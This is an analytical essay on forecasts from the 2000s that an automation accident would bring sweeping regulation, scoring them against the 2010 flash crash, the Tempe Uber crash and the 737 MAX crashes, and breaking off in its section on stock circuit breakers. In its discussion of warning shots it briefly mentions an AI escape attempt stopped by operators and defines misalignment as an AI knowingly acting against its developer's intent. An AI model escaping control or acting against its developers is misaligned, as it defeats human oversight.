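# Predictions in the 2000s that an automation accident would bring sweeping regulation, and how they fared

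## What the question is and how the predictions can be scored

In the 2000s a few writers on machine ethics, the study of how to make computers act within moral limits, predicted that a computer system acting without human oversight would soon cause a catastrophe. At least one report of the period predicted a political response as large as the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three later cases come closest to testing the forecast. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share indices down by a further five or six percent within minutes, before prices rebounded almost as fast. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people, after flight-control software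 repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

Whether the forecast held up depends a good deal on what counts as an automation accident and what counts as a regulatory response, so we define those terms first.

### What counts as an automation accident

An automation accident is an event in which a computer system takes an action without a human approving it at that moment, and that action is a main cause of serious harm. The 737 MAX, for example, carried software called MCAS that could lower the aircraft's nose without a pilot's command. According to the magazine Business Jet Traveler, US regulators warned on 7 November 2018 that MCAS could force the aircraft into a dive if it received faulty input from the angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

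Ordinary mechanical failures differ from automation accidents. The philosopher Tony Beavers, reviewing Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in 2009, gave the example of a toaster that bursts into flames and burns down a house. The toaster caused the fire because it was defective, whereas some machines select a course of action before they act. An accident can involve both kinds of failure. The bad sensor on the 737 MAX was an ordinary fault, but the software responded to it by putting the plane into a dive. Wallach and Allen (2008) described a harder case on their blog, in which a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army killed nine soldiers in October 2007. Whether that was an automation accident or a mechanical failure depends on whether the gun's computer aimed and fired or a part jammed.

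Misuse is a separate category, in which a person deliberately uses the machine to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe this split between misuse and accident as the prevailing one in the field, but argue that it is incomplete. Their example is the Tempe crash. The car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to have prevented the collision, but Uber's engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. On their account, the pressures on the engineers belong in the causal chain as much as the software does. Tempe still counts as an automation accident, since the car was driving itself and the definition requires automation to be a main cause, not the only one. But a regulator who accepts their account will want different rules from one who blames a weak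 vision system.

An automation accident can be a mistake or a case of misalignment. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a longer report on AI safety, uses "mistakes" for cases where an AI system causes harm without realising it, and "misalignment" for cases where it knowingly does something its developer did not intend.

The definition also requires actual harm, which leaves out near misses. Current AI law mostly does the same, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) becomes a "critical safety incident" only if death, injury or property damage follows. In public health, by contrast, a single case of smallpox triggers a duty to notify under World Health Organization rules. Near misses can also prompt regulators to act, and a comparison of three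 disasters will not capture that.

### How the United States government responds

Most federal regulation starts from a statute. Congress gives an agency authority over an activity, or orders it to solve a particular problem, and the agency writes rules within that authority. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists nine common reasons why an agency might start writing a rule. Accidents are among them, along with petitions, lawsuits, new data and presidential directives.

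An ordinary rule takes a long time to make. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, generally for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 or more. It must respond to the major criticisms, and it may rewrite or drop the proposal. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule that generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a rule with large economic effects. The White House reviews significant rules twice during this process. The usual waiting periods alone add up to about 60 days for a small rule and 90 to 120 for a large one, not counting drafting and review. If a rule follows an accident much faster than this, the agency probably used an emergency exception or had already written part of the rule.

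Agencies do use the emergency exceptions. An agency with "good cause", such as an urgent threat to public safety, can skip the proposal, issue an interim final rule that takes effect immediately, and take comments afterwards. Some agencies can also issue emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, can do so when its head finds an air-safety emergency that requires immediate action, as *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) explains. Three days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the aircraft, effective the same day.

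Guidance is a softer alternative to rules, in which an agency tells companies how it reads the law or what it would like them to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) notes that guidance generally does not bind anyone, needs no comment period, and can be issued and revoked more quickly than rules. The boundary between the two is not perfectly clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) describes an appeals court that declined to review a document labelled "Final Guidance" because companies could ignore it without legal consequences. It also describes an opinion that an interpretation can amount to final action if the agency treats it as binding. Guidance counts below as part of a response, but not as a binding rule.

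In an enforcement case, an agency or a prosecutor accuses a particular firm or person of breaking an existing law. The fine, settlement or sentence binds only that party. Even a very large fine can leave the legal duties of a company's competitors unchanged.

News coverage of an accident tends not to distinguish between measures that politicians have proposed, those they have adopted and those in force. A proposal binds nobody, even if it is a bill that has passed one chamber of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Government Accountability Office has said proposed rules do not impose "certain and final requirements". The Office of the Federal Register notes that an agency may delay or withdraw even a final rule before its effective date. Some rules also set a compliance date later than the effective date. Even when a rule is in force, the agency can revoke it after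 another round of notice and comment, a court can set it aside, or Congress can void it, if it is new, by a resolution that the President signs.

### Focusing events and warning shots

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The term goes back to John Kingdon, who thought that people in government often don't notice a problem until there is a crisis or disaster. *During Disaster* (2021), an article on long-running crises, finds Kingdon's definition imprecise and prefers Thomas Birkland's tighter 1997 definition, which starts from events that are sudden and relatively rare. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events, a useful qualifier because nobody knows on the day of a disaster whether attention will follow. If it does, it may open a policy window, a short period when attention, a ready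 proposal and political will coincide and major change can pass. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, focusing events operate differently at different times and in different fields of policy.

The nearest equivalent in writing about AI is the "warning shot", an AI-caused event short of global catastrophe that people expect to persuade others of larger dangers and prompt strong action. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano and describes a disagreement over its scope. Some writers include any AI-caused event that raises concern, even an escape attempt that operators stop before it does harm, while others reserve the term for disasters with consequences such as mass death. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the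 race to build advanced AI, uses the second sense when it describes a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment".

Other definitions count an event as a warning shot only if it changes minds. The opening post of *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, required an event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. One reply objected that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for pandemics. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the more basic objection that such a definition is circular, because it amounts to saying that an event will convince me if it is the kind of event that convinces me. That seems right, and it means that the claim that warning shots change minds cannot be tested, since any event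 that failed to change minds would not count as a warning shot.

The three accidents therefore qualify because of what the machines did, regardless of how legislators responded. They are also among the best-known accidents of their kind, which if anything should bias the comparison towards finding a large response.

### A scale for comparing responses

The scale below is a homemade device and comes from no published source. It has five parts.

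| Part | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Reach | The widest group that the binding rules cover: a component, a firm, an industry, or several industries |
| Instrument | Statute, agency rule, emergency order, enforcement case or voluntary guidance |
| Speed | Days from the accident to the first binding measure, and days to the first statute |
| Prior agenda | The share of the response that someone had already proposed before the accident: little, some or most |
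| State in late 2026 | In force at full strength, weakened, replaced or ended |

A rule can have strong legal force but narrow reach. An airworthiness directive, the FAA's usual tool for a fault in a particular aircraft or engine, is a legally enforceable rule under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the relevant part of the federal code. It scores high on force but at the bottom of the scale for reach, because it deals with an unsafe condition in one product.

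Regulatory speed must be timed both to the first measure of any kind and to the first broad one, because the quickest measures are usually narrow. The result also depends on the starting point, as the 737 MAX shows. The FAA issued its first directive nine days after the first crash. Its grounding order came 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second.

The prior agenda is the hardest part to score. Every spring and autumn, agencies publish a list of the rules they are working on, and bills and petitions carry dates, so someone can compare these earlier proposals with what passed after the accident. But the documents don't show whether an old proposal would have advanced without the accident, so the scale has only three coarse grades and no percentages.

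A measure no longer in force in 2026 may have been replaced rather than have failed. The FAA rescinded its grounding order in November 2020, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that a new airworthiness directive would take over for the existing US fleet and require corrective action before any further flight. The fair entry for the grounding order's state in 2026 is therefore "replaced".

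A response counts as sweeping if it includes binding rules, now in force, that reach beyond the failed component or firm to a whole industry's use of automation, or to automation in several industries. A safety standard that every maker of self-driving cars had to meet would count. Grounding every 737 MAX would not, nor would a huge fine for one company or voluntary guidelines for all carmakers. General safety laws are hard to classify because a law about how regulators approve aircraft, for example, covers automated controls along with seats and landing gear. Such a law counts only to the extent that it changes what companies must do about automation.

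By this standard, a response to an automation accident could be sweeping and still fall well short of the response to 11 September. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which imposed new obligations on banks, telephone companies and others, 45 days after the attacks. Within ten weeks of the attacks, a second statute had created a federal agency to take over airport security.

### Why the forecast has separate parts

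Anyone who predicts that an automation disaster will soon bring strong regulation is making four claims: that the accident will happen, that it will happen by some date, that it will have a certain kind of cause, and that a certain response will follow. The chance that the whole forecast comes true is the product of the chances of its parts, each taken on the assumption that the earlier parts have come true:

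P(whole forecast) = P(accident) × P(on time) × P(expected cause) × P(expected response)

Suppose a forecaster gives these parts chances of 95, 70, 70 and 30 percent. The whole prediction then has about a 14 percent chance of coming true, even though the forecaster considered the accident itself nearly certain.

Parts of the same prediction can fare differently, as Wallach and Allen's did. In their blog post of October 2008 they called a disaster "just a matter of time", a forecast with no deadline, which can hardly turn out false. In the book, published a month later, they expected one within the next few years, as Beavers quotes them. If "a few" means five, only the flash crash happened in time, and it killed nobody, so whether it was a catastrophe is debatable. They also thought the cause would probably lie in circumstances that the designers could not predict. That does not describe Tempe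 well, where engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency braking. Wallach and Allen wrote that commercial and military imperatives would make the trend towards unsupervised machines hard to stop, and their post does not forecast new law.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lists eight conditions that an event must meet before it leads to effective action on AI. The event has to happen, and early enough to matter. It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of calling for more, and somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. Only the first two conditions concern whether and when the event occurs, so a forecaster may be right about the accident even if most of the other conditions are not met.

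## What was predicted between 2000 and 2010

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, made the most explicit forecast of the decade in *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published on 13 November 2008. Most of the book deals with whether engineers can build computers that weigh moral considerations before they act. On page 4, Wallach and Allen predict a disaster as a reason to take that question seriously.

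### The predicted accident

Wallach had raised the idea two years earlier, in a lecture on 10 December 2006 that was printed the next year. Wallach (2007) suggested that the world might be "just on the cusp of the first crisis" caused by a machine doing something nobody had anticipated. Wallach thought this had partly happened already, because automated trading had worsened the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Wallach was tentative about timing, and there is nothing about new laws in the passage on the possible crisis.

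By the autumn of 2008 the prediction was no longer tentative. In their October blog post, Wallach and Allen (2008) treated a disaster as certain, and the book added a deadline. In a review, Beavers quotes the book's prediction, on page 4, of "a catastrophic incident brought about by a computer system" that makes a decision without human oversight. The words "within the next few years" are outside the quotation marks, so the deadline is strictly Beavers's paraphrase. But it fits the book's opening, which describes a disaster in 2012, four years after publication.

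The reviewer for *Yale Scientific* retells that opening. Cascading blackouts hit the US East Coast. National screening software treats them as possible terrorism and moves itself to the highest security level, which locks down airports and forces planes to land. In the confusion two planes collide, killing the people aboard. Every program in the story follows its rules correctly, and people die because of how the systems trigger one another. The retelling ends with the deaths and mentions no hearings or new laws.

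Wallach's 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, was more specific about where the harm would come from. It named "power grids, financial networks, or lethal weapons systems" as the most likely sources. Including finance looks right given what happened in 2010, but the list leaves out the cars and airliners that killed people in 2018 and 2019. The article gives no date by which the harm should occur.

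### How much "catastrophic" and "few years" cover

Wallach and Allen used the word "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software agents. Another reviewer of the book objected in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that this puts very different things in one class. An electrical grid can fail too quickly for people to step in, but a company that sends data-mining programs around the web can't use that reason to justify a lack of human oversight. The breadth also matters for scoring, because a forecast that covers grids, stock exchanges, medical software and guns is much more likely to come true, and to do so sooner, than one about robots alone.

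"Catastrophic" is harder to define. The authors wrote of the disaster as still to come, although they already knew of two earlier incidents. One was the 2003 blackout in North America, which they used as an example of software acting with almost no time for human intervention. The other was in 2007, when a South African gun killed nine soldiers. Either they doubted that a computer's decision had caused these incidents, or they had something worse in mind.

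If they meant more than nine deaths, the first of the three later cases to qualify is the 737 MAX crash of October 2018, almost ten years after the book. If a large financial shock counts even when nobody dies, the flash crash fulfilled the prediction within 18 months. Whether the prediction was correct, or right about the event but at least five years too early, therefore depends on a word they did not define. The scenario of colliding planes suggests that they were thinking of deaths, so the first reading seems slightly more likely.

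### What Wallach and Allen expected from legislators

*Moral Machines* also makes a political forecast in its last chapter, roughly two hundred pages after the forecast about the accident. Wallach (2010) read parts of the chapter aloud at a colloquium in December 2008. According to the passage, legislatures will probably face "demands to restrict research or even ban outright the development of sophisticated AI systems" long before they consider giving rights to robots.

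Wallach and Allen attributed these demands to public confusion, anxiety and fear about how future technologies might transform human identity and community, not to the disaster on page 4. Such demands could arise without an accident and would not necessarily become law. Wallach and Allen did not predict which side would win, but they thought political factors would matter more than robots' actual abilities in deciding whether governments regulated or outlawed some research. They also worried that officials would struggle to tell real social problems from speculative ones.

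Wallach and Allen expected a much milder response to ordinary accidents. They borrowed an example from Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, in which computers drive half the cars on US highways and annual road deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. The question was whether the manufacturers would get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits over the remaining deaths. Wallach and Allen answered that there would be lawsuits, with and without merit, and that existing law, insurance and court precedent would handle them. They also expected companies to petition legislatures for additional laws to help manage their liability, which is the only legislative response to accidents they describe in any detail.

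### The item that mentioned 9/11

The comparison with 9/11 comes from a different source, a September 2007 news item on the technology site CNET. The item is known from a one-line summary on bioethics.com, which gives the prediction that the political response would be "on par with 9/11". Neither the item's full wording nor the identity of the person who made the prediction has been confirmed.

Circumstantial evidence points to Wallach. The item appeared just after the second Singularity Summit, a conference about artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on 11 September that about 600 people had attended it in San Francisco the weekend before. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) had listed Wallach among the speakers, and BioEdge's *Is Your Toaster a Moral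 Agent?* describes a talk there in which Wallach asked whether a machine's lack of emotions might be a moral advantage. Wallach had therefore spoken publicly on the relevant subject shortly before the item appeared, nine months after warning of a first crisis caused by a machine.

Others in the room could also have made the prediction and its comparison with 9/11. James Hughes, the director of IEET, warned the same audience about the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected more than 50 million computers. He suggested that if advanced AI proved dangerous enough, perhaps only governments should own it, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey covers Hughes's remarks at some length but mentions neither Wallach nor any comparison with 9/11. Attributing the prediction to Wallach is only a reasonable guess. The passages on public policy that Wallach read from the book the following year do not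 include the comparison.

### What a response on par with 9/11 would involve

The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and three main laws followed. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and became law 45 days after the attacks. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act followed 69 days after the attacks. It gave the new Transportation Security Administration a year to replace most of the private contractors who screened passengers with federal employees. President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, 440 days after the attacks, and the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 existing agencies.

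Parts of the response to 9/11 had been proposed before the attacks. The Hart-Rudman commission, a panel on national security, had recommended a homeland security agency early in 2001, and the Justice Department had already sought some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers. Congress set expiry dates for several of those powers, and some lapsed in March 2020. On the scale used here, the response gets top scores for reach, instrument and speed, "some" for prior agenda, and a mixed score for duration.

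In an equivalent response to an automation accident, Congress might pass a statute within about six weeks on software that acts without human approval, covering several industries. A month after that, it would create a federal agency to take over the testing of such software from the companies that make it. Within fifteen months, it would merge parts of the aviation, road-safety and financial regulators into a single department.

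That is a very high bar, partly because the attackers of 2001 were an enemy who might strike again, and legislators responding to a faulty program would have no comparable enemy to fight. A forecaster speaking loosely may have meant only that the reaction would be intense and fast, but the surviving phrase is "on par", which taken literally requires something like the list above.

### What internet experts told Pew in 2006

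In 2006, Pew Research Center asked internet experts about a related scenario for its survey report *The Future of the Internet II*. In the scenario, by 2020 automated systems would remove people so completely from activities such as surveillance, security and tracking that dangers would go unrecognised until they were "impossible to reverse". Pew wrote the scenario to provoke debate and did not present it as the most likely future.

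Pew described a slow loss of control that nobody would notice in time, unlike the sudden event, obvious to everyone, that Wallach and Allen predicted. Such a gradual danger would produce no focusing event and probably no rush to legislate.

Those who rejected the scenario included many engineers and computer scientists. David Clark of MIT expected automated agents to be helpful and a nuisance, but thought people would still be able to regulate them. Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society's board, pointed out that nobody had yet found a way for a computer to stop someone pulling out its plug. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University argued that heavy automation of earlier jobs, such as the telephone operator's, had not led to dangers and dependencies. The programmer Seth Finkelstein, the most dismissive, called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away.

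Alejandro Pisanty, of the internet address body ICANN, wrote jokingly that perhaps engineers had better start putting hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes and simple overrides into automated cars, and that people should learn to recover their life savings from a bank with pencil and paper. The accidents of 2010 to 2019 took place in the same three fields: aircraft, cars and finance.

However, Pew Research Center found many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers who thought parts of the scenario deserved serious discussion. Their arguments were mostly about complexity. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, said that the desire to install new systems was growing faster than the science of how their failures spread. The writer Howard Rheingold thought power grids were already too complex to always control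 predictably. Elle Tracy, a consultant, blamed a software industry culture that put pride in programming ahead of testing and fixing bugs. Henry Potts of University College London came closest to anticipating the flash crash, four years before it happened. He wrote that standard decision-making software used by stock market traders had already produced unplanned and unwanted effects.

A tally of who agreed or disagreed with Pew's scenario would be a poor measure of how many expected a fatal accident, because someone could accept the first half of the automation forecast and still vote against the scenario. Glenn Ricart, an Internet Society trustee, believed that automation would have unintended consequences and that some of them might "endanger or take human life", but he rejected the claim that these consequences would be impossible to reverse and expected engineers to go on improving the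 systems. Many of the engineers who disagreed with the scenario objected to the same claim.

One respondent, the internet consultant Sean Mead, also predicted what would follow an accident. He compared the process to germs provoking an immune response. He expected autonomous technology to cause problems, and said the eventual effect of the first damage would be "to install safeguards that protect us from long-lasting damage". Like the full forecast, this has harm followed by a protective reaction, but it is much more modest than a second 9/11. Mead did not say whether the safeguards would be laws or engineering fixes, how far they would reach or how long they would take. A software patch to one model of aircraft would fit the analogy. An immune response is also specific to the germ that provoked it, which makes it closer to an airworthiness directive than to a general law on automation, though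 Mead may not have meant the comparison to go that far.

### Warnings about finance and weapons

Outside machine ethics, most well-known warnings were each about a single field. In 2007 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, argued that makers of critical software should back their claims of dependability with explicit evidence. In July 2009 Paul Wilmott, a specialist in mathematical finance, warned in the *New York Times* that high-speed trading could destabilise the stock market. The next month Senator Ted Kaufman of Delaware asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, for a broad review of how those markets worked.

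Wilmott's warning covers the accident but not the regulation that was supposed to follow. Kaufman and the committee were asking for action before an accident, which is different from predicting that an accident would bring it about. Their requests still matter because the proposals would already be available if a crash came.

The US Defense Department sponsored research on the risks of military robots while also seeking more uses for autonomy. Wallach and Allen (2008) described a Navy-sponsored report by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney on the risk, ethics and design of autonomous military robots, for which Allen had been an outside consultant. Less than two years later, Wallach and Allen posted a March 2010 memorandum in which Ashton Carter, an under secretary of defense, told a task force to look for "more aggressive applications of autonomy" in military equipment. The memorandum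 came after the South African gun accident. It supports Wallach and Allen's view that military demand would be hard to stop, and it fits poorly with the idea that one bad accident would turn governments against autonomous machines.

### Who made the full forecast

The table sets out the forecasts by what each one contains.

| Forecast | Accident | Deadline | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
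| Wallach, lecture, December 2006 | A first crisis, possibly close | None | None |
| Pew Research Center, scenario, 2006 | Dangers recognised too late to reverse | 2020 | None |
| Sean Mead, reply to Pew, 2006 | Problems and initial damage | None of its own | Safeguards of unstated size |
| CNET item, September 2007, speaker unconfirmed | Implied by the response | Unconfirmed | "On par with 9/11" |
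| Wallach and Allen, blog post, October 2008 | A human disaster | None | None |
| *Moral Machines*, November 2008 | A catastrophic incident | "Within the next few years" | Demands for limits or bans, from a separate cause |
| Wallach, article, 2009 | Harm from grids, finance or weapons | None | Asks whether to ban AI research |

Only the CNET item predicts a large political response to an accident, and nobody can say for certain who made that prediction. Mead's answer includes mild versions of both the accident and the response. *Moral Machines* includes both but doesn't connect them. Forecasts of an accident were fairly common in the 2000s, but few covered what legislators would do about one. The idea that thinkers of the decade commonly expected an automation disaster to bring sweeping regulation therefore comes mostly from later readers combining separate claims.

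The predictions also differ widely in the response they require. A single bill or petition would confirm that legislatures faced demands to restrict AI research, but it would be almost no evidence about regulation. Mead's forecast requires safeguards of some kind after the damage, so a response could easily fulfill it without amounting to sweeping regulation, which the previous section defined as binding rules across one or more industries. The CNET prediction requires still more, with a set of statutes and new agencies within months.

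"The next few years" can fairly be read as three to five, which puts the deadline between late 2011 and late 2013. Wallach and Allen's other remarks are consistent with that. In the October 2008 post, they expected computer scientists to spend the next five to ten years on systems for limited settings, such as finance, medicine and service robots in the home. They believed that the limited machines already in use could cause a disaster well before anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence.

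### What the authors said afterwards

Wallach and Allen do not seem to have claimed that the flash crash fulfilled their prediction. In May 2010, the month of the crash, they posted on their blog about drone strikes, the hacking of car computers and experiments with knife-wielding robots. They focused on a different technological disaster, the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which they treated as a cautionary tale about faith in technology. None of the surviving posts from that month discusses the crash, though the text of one post, from 14 May, is missing. In August 2012, within their deadline and in the same year as their imagined disaster, a faulty trading program flooded the US stock market with orders. Wallach and Allen posted a newspaper report of it without reminding readers of their prediction.

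Wallach and Allen later wrote about the political response in rather different terms. In an article he announced in January 2012, Wallach argued that neglecting safety invites crises, and that disasters and the reaction to them can "stultify technological progress in irrational ways". This is the closest his signed writing comes to the CNET prediction. He links accidents to the reaction and treats a strong reaction as a danger in itself, but he claims only that this can happen and gives no date or scale. Allen was more doubtful that a crackdown could work. In a *New York Times* column on Christmas Day 2011, he allowed that prohibitionists might succeed in some areas, perhaps robot weapons, but did not believe they could contain the spread of autonomous machines into homes, public spaces and the software of banks and shops.

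By 2015 the forecast had become much broader. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) predicted that social disruptions, public health and economic crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies "will increase dramatically over the next 20 years". The deadline, 2035, is clearer than the one in *Moral Machines*, but almost everything else is vaguer. The prediction covers genetics and nanotechnology as well as computers, and it gives no starting count of crises from which to measure an increase. Few modern disasters occur without some technology that helped make them possible, so it is hard to imagine anything except two remarkably quiet decades proving the prediction wrong.

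Wallach's reasons were more careful than the prediction. Wallach argued that societies increasingly rely on complex systems that nobody fully understands, and that innovation is moving faster than ethical and legal oversight. Wallach also listed several ways such systems fail, including wrongdoing, design flaws, neglected low-probability risks and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several parts fail together although nobody has done anything wrong. The 2012 scenario was close to a normal accident. Legislators have someone to blame and something to ban when the cause is a design flaw or a decision to cut corners, so the kind of failure may affect the response as much as the number of deaths does.

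In the 2015 talk, Wallach said that the prediction was meant to encourage action that would prove it wrong, so its failure could mean that the warning worked. Someone issuing a warning also has little reason to choose a cautious probability. Wallach was not hoping for sweeping regulation. With the law professor Gary Marchant, Wallach proposed committees to coordinate the oversight of each new technology, with instructions to avoid regulation wherever possible. Wallach made an exception for lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted a firm principle that machines must not make decisions that kill people.

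Years later, Wallach and Allen looked back at *Moral Machines* in a podcast episode, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen* (Kaspersen and Wallach). Allen said it would be interesting to see how wrong the book had been about certain technologies. He gave the example of speech recognition, which the book had described as poor, and said Apple put Siri on the iPhone sooner than he would have predicted. He also said that people had died because they misunderstood what "self-driving" means, and suggested that Tesla drivers might need simulator training like pilots get.

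## The 2010 flash crash

The flash crash fell within Wallach and Allen's deadline. It began with the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and spread to ordinary shares. Two federal agencies therefore had to deal with it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, and they ended up with very different rules.

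### How prices fell and recovered

By 2 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had already lost about 1.5 percent, partly over fears about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or how long the sale should last, according to a joint report that SEC and CFTC staff published on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

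The instruction is sensible on an ordinary day because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, but that was not true on 6 May. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to end the day holding almost nothing. They quickly passed the contracts to one another, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Every resale raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. If trading doubles from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, a 9 percent rule doubles the sales from 9,000 to 18,000, even if no new buyer has arrived.

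The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

Shares fared worse. The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), told a House subcommittee five days after the crash, in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, that the Dow had lost 573 points in five minutes and reached a low 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. Some firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn. Schapiro suggested that trading programs built on past patterns might shut themselves down when prices stopped resembling those patterns. The fall also triggered stop-loss orders, standing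 instructions to sell at any available price once a share drops to a chosen level. Where no real buyers remained, these orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at a price nobody expected to pay, such as one cent. One stock that had opened above $40 sold for one cent. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37 percent, and more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds (investment funds that trade like shares) briefly lost over half their value. Schapiro said that automated systems "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", whereas a person would probably have stopped such sales.

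The Dow then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and it closed down 3.2 percent. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) put the loss within 20 minutes at $862 billion, nearly all of which was recovered the same afternoon. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before that period. The cancellations covered 286 securities. But the exchanges chose the 60 percent threshold after the event, so an investor's sale at a 55 percent discount stood, while some investors who had bought at low prices during the panic had their purchases cancelled.

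### The dispute over the cause

The staff report attributed the crash to the large sell program, which ran when trading was already thin and traders were already nervous. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the order was being filled. The second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the program was set to sell 9 percent of volume however fast volume grew. CME Group also had an obvious interest in its conclusion that its markets had functioned properly.

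Press accounts tended to blame the high-frequency traders. In a 2017 study in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues used the records of every E-mini account from 3 to 6 May. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the first three days, then looked at what the same accounts did on 6 May, the day of the crash. The second-by-second relationship between the high-frequency traders' purchases and the price did not change as prices fell, but the relationship for slower market makers did. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the researchers add that high-frequency traders, unlike traditional market makers, buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall.

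The study is good evidence that these firms did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. It does not show that they were harmless, since behaviour that is normally harmless can do damage when a huge order arrives. It is also not an independent check on the staff report, because the staff drew on an early version of the paper and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

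A third explanation came almost five years later, in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulation that had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Sarao used "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's complaint, a program typically kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders visible to other traders at once, each one price step from the next. Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC 2016). The original criminal charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge imposed one year of home detention, after Sarao had helped the government identify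 other cheats.

Sarao admitted manipulating the price on the day of the crash, but this doesn't establish that he caused it, and he did the same on at least eleven other days without a comparable crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, analyzed detailed market data and agreed with the staff report. They blamed market conditions and a large sell order that the seller executed in an especially disruptive way. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

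On the better-supported account, the crash was an automation accident, though it would count largely as misuse if Sarao had been the main cause. People chose and started the sell program, but nobody approved the individual sales, and nobody at the fund had set it to stop if the price collapsed. In one respect, the crash fits the prediction in *Moral Machines* better than Tempe or the 737 MAX does, because the damage came from programs triggering one another, as in the book's 2012 scenario. The harm fits less well, since prices recovered within half an hour and the exchanges undid the worst trades.

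### Pausing a single stock

The stock market already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a very large fall. They were introduced after the crash of October 1987, but they did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow never quite fell 10 percent, the lowest threshold. After 2:30 p.m., only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading. No rule across all the exchanges halted trading in a single stock when its price moved wildly.

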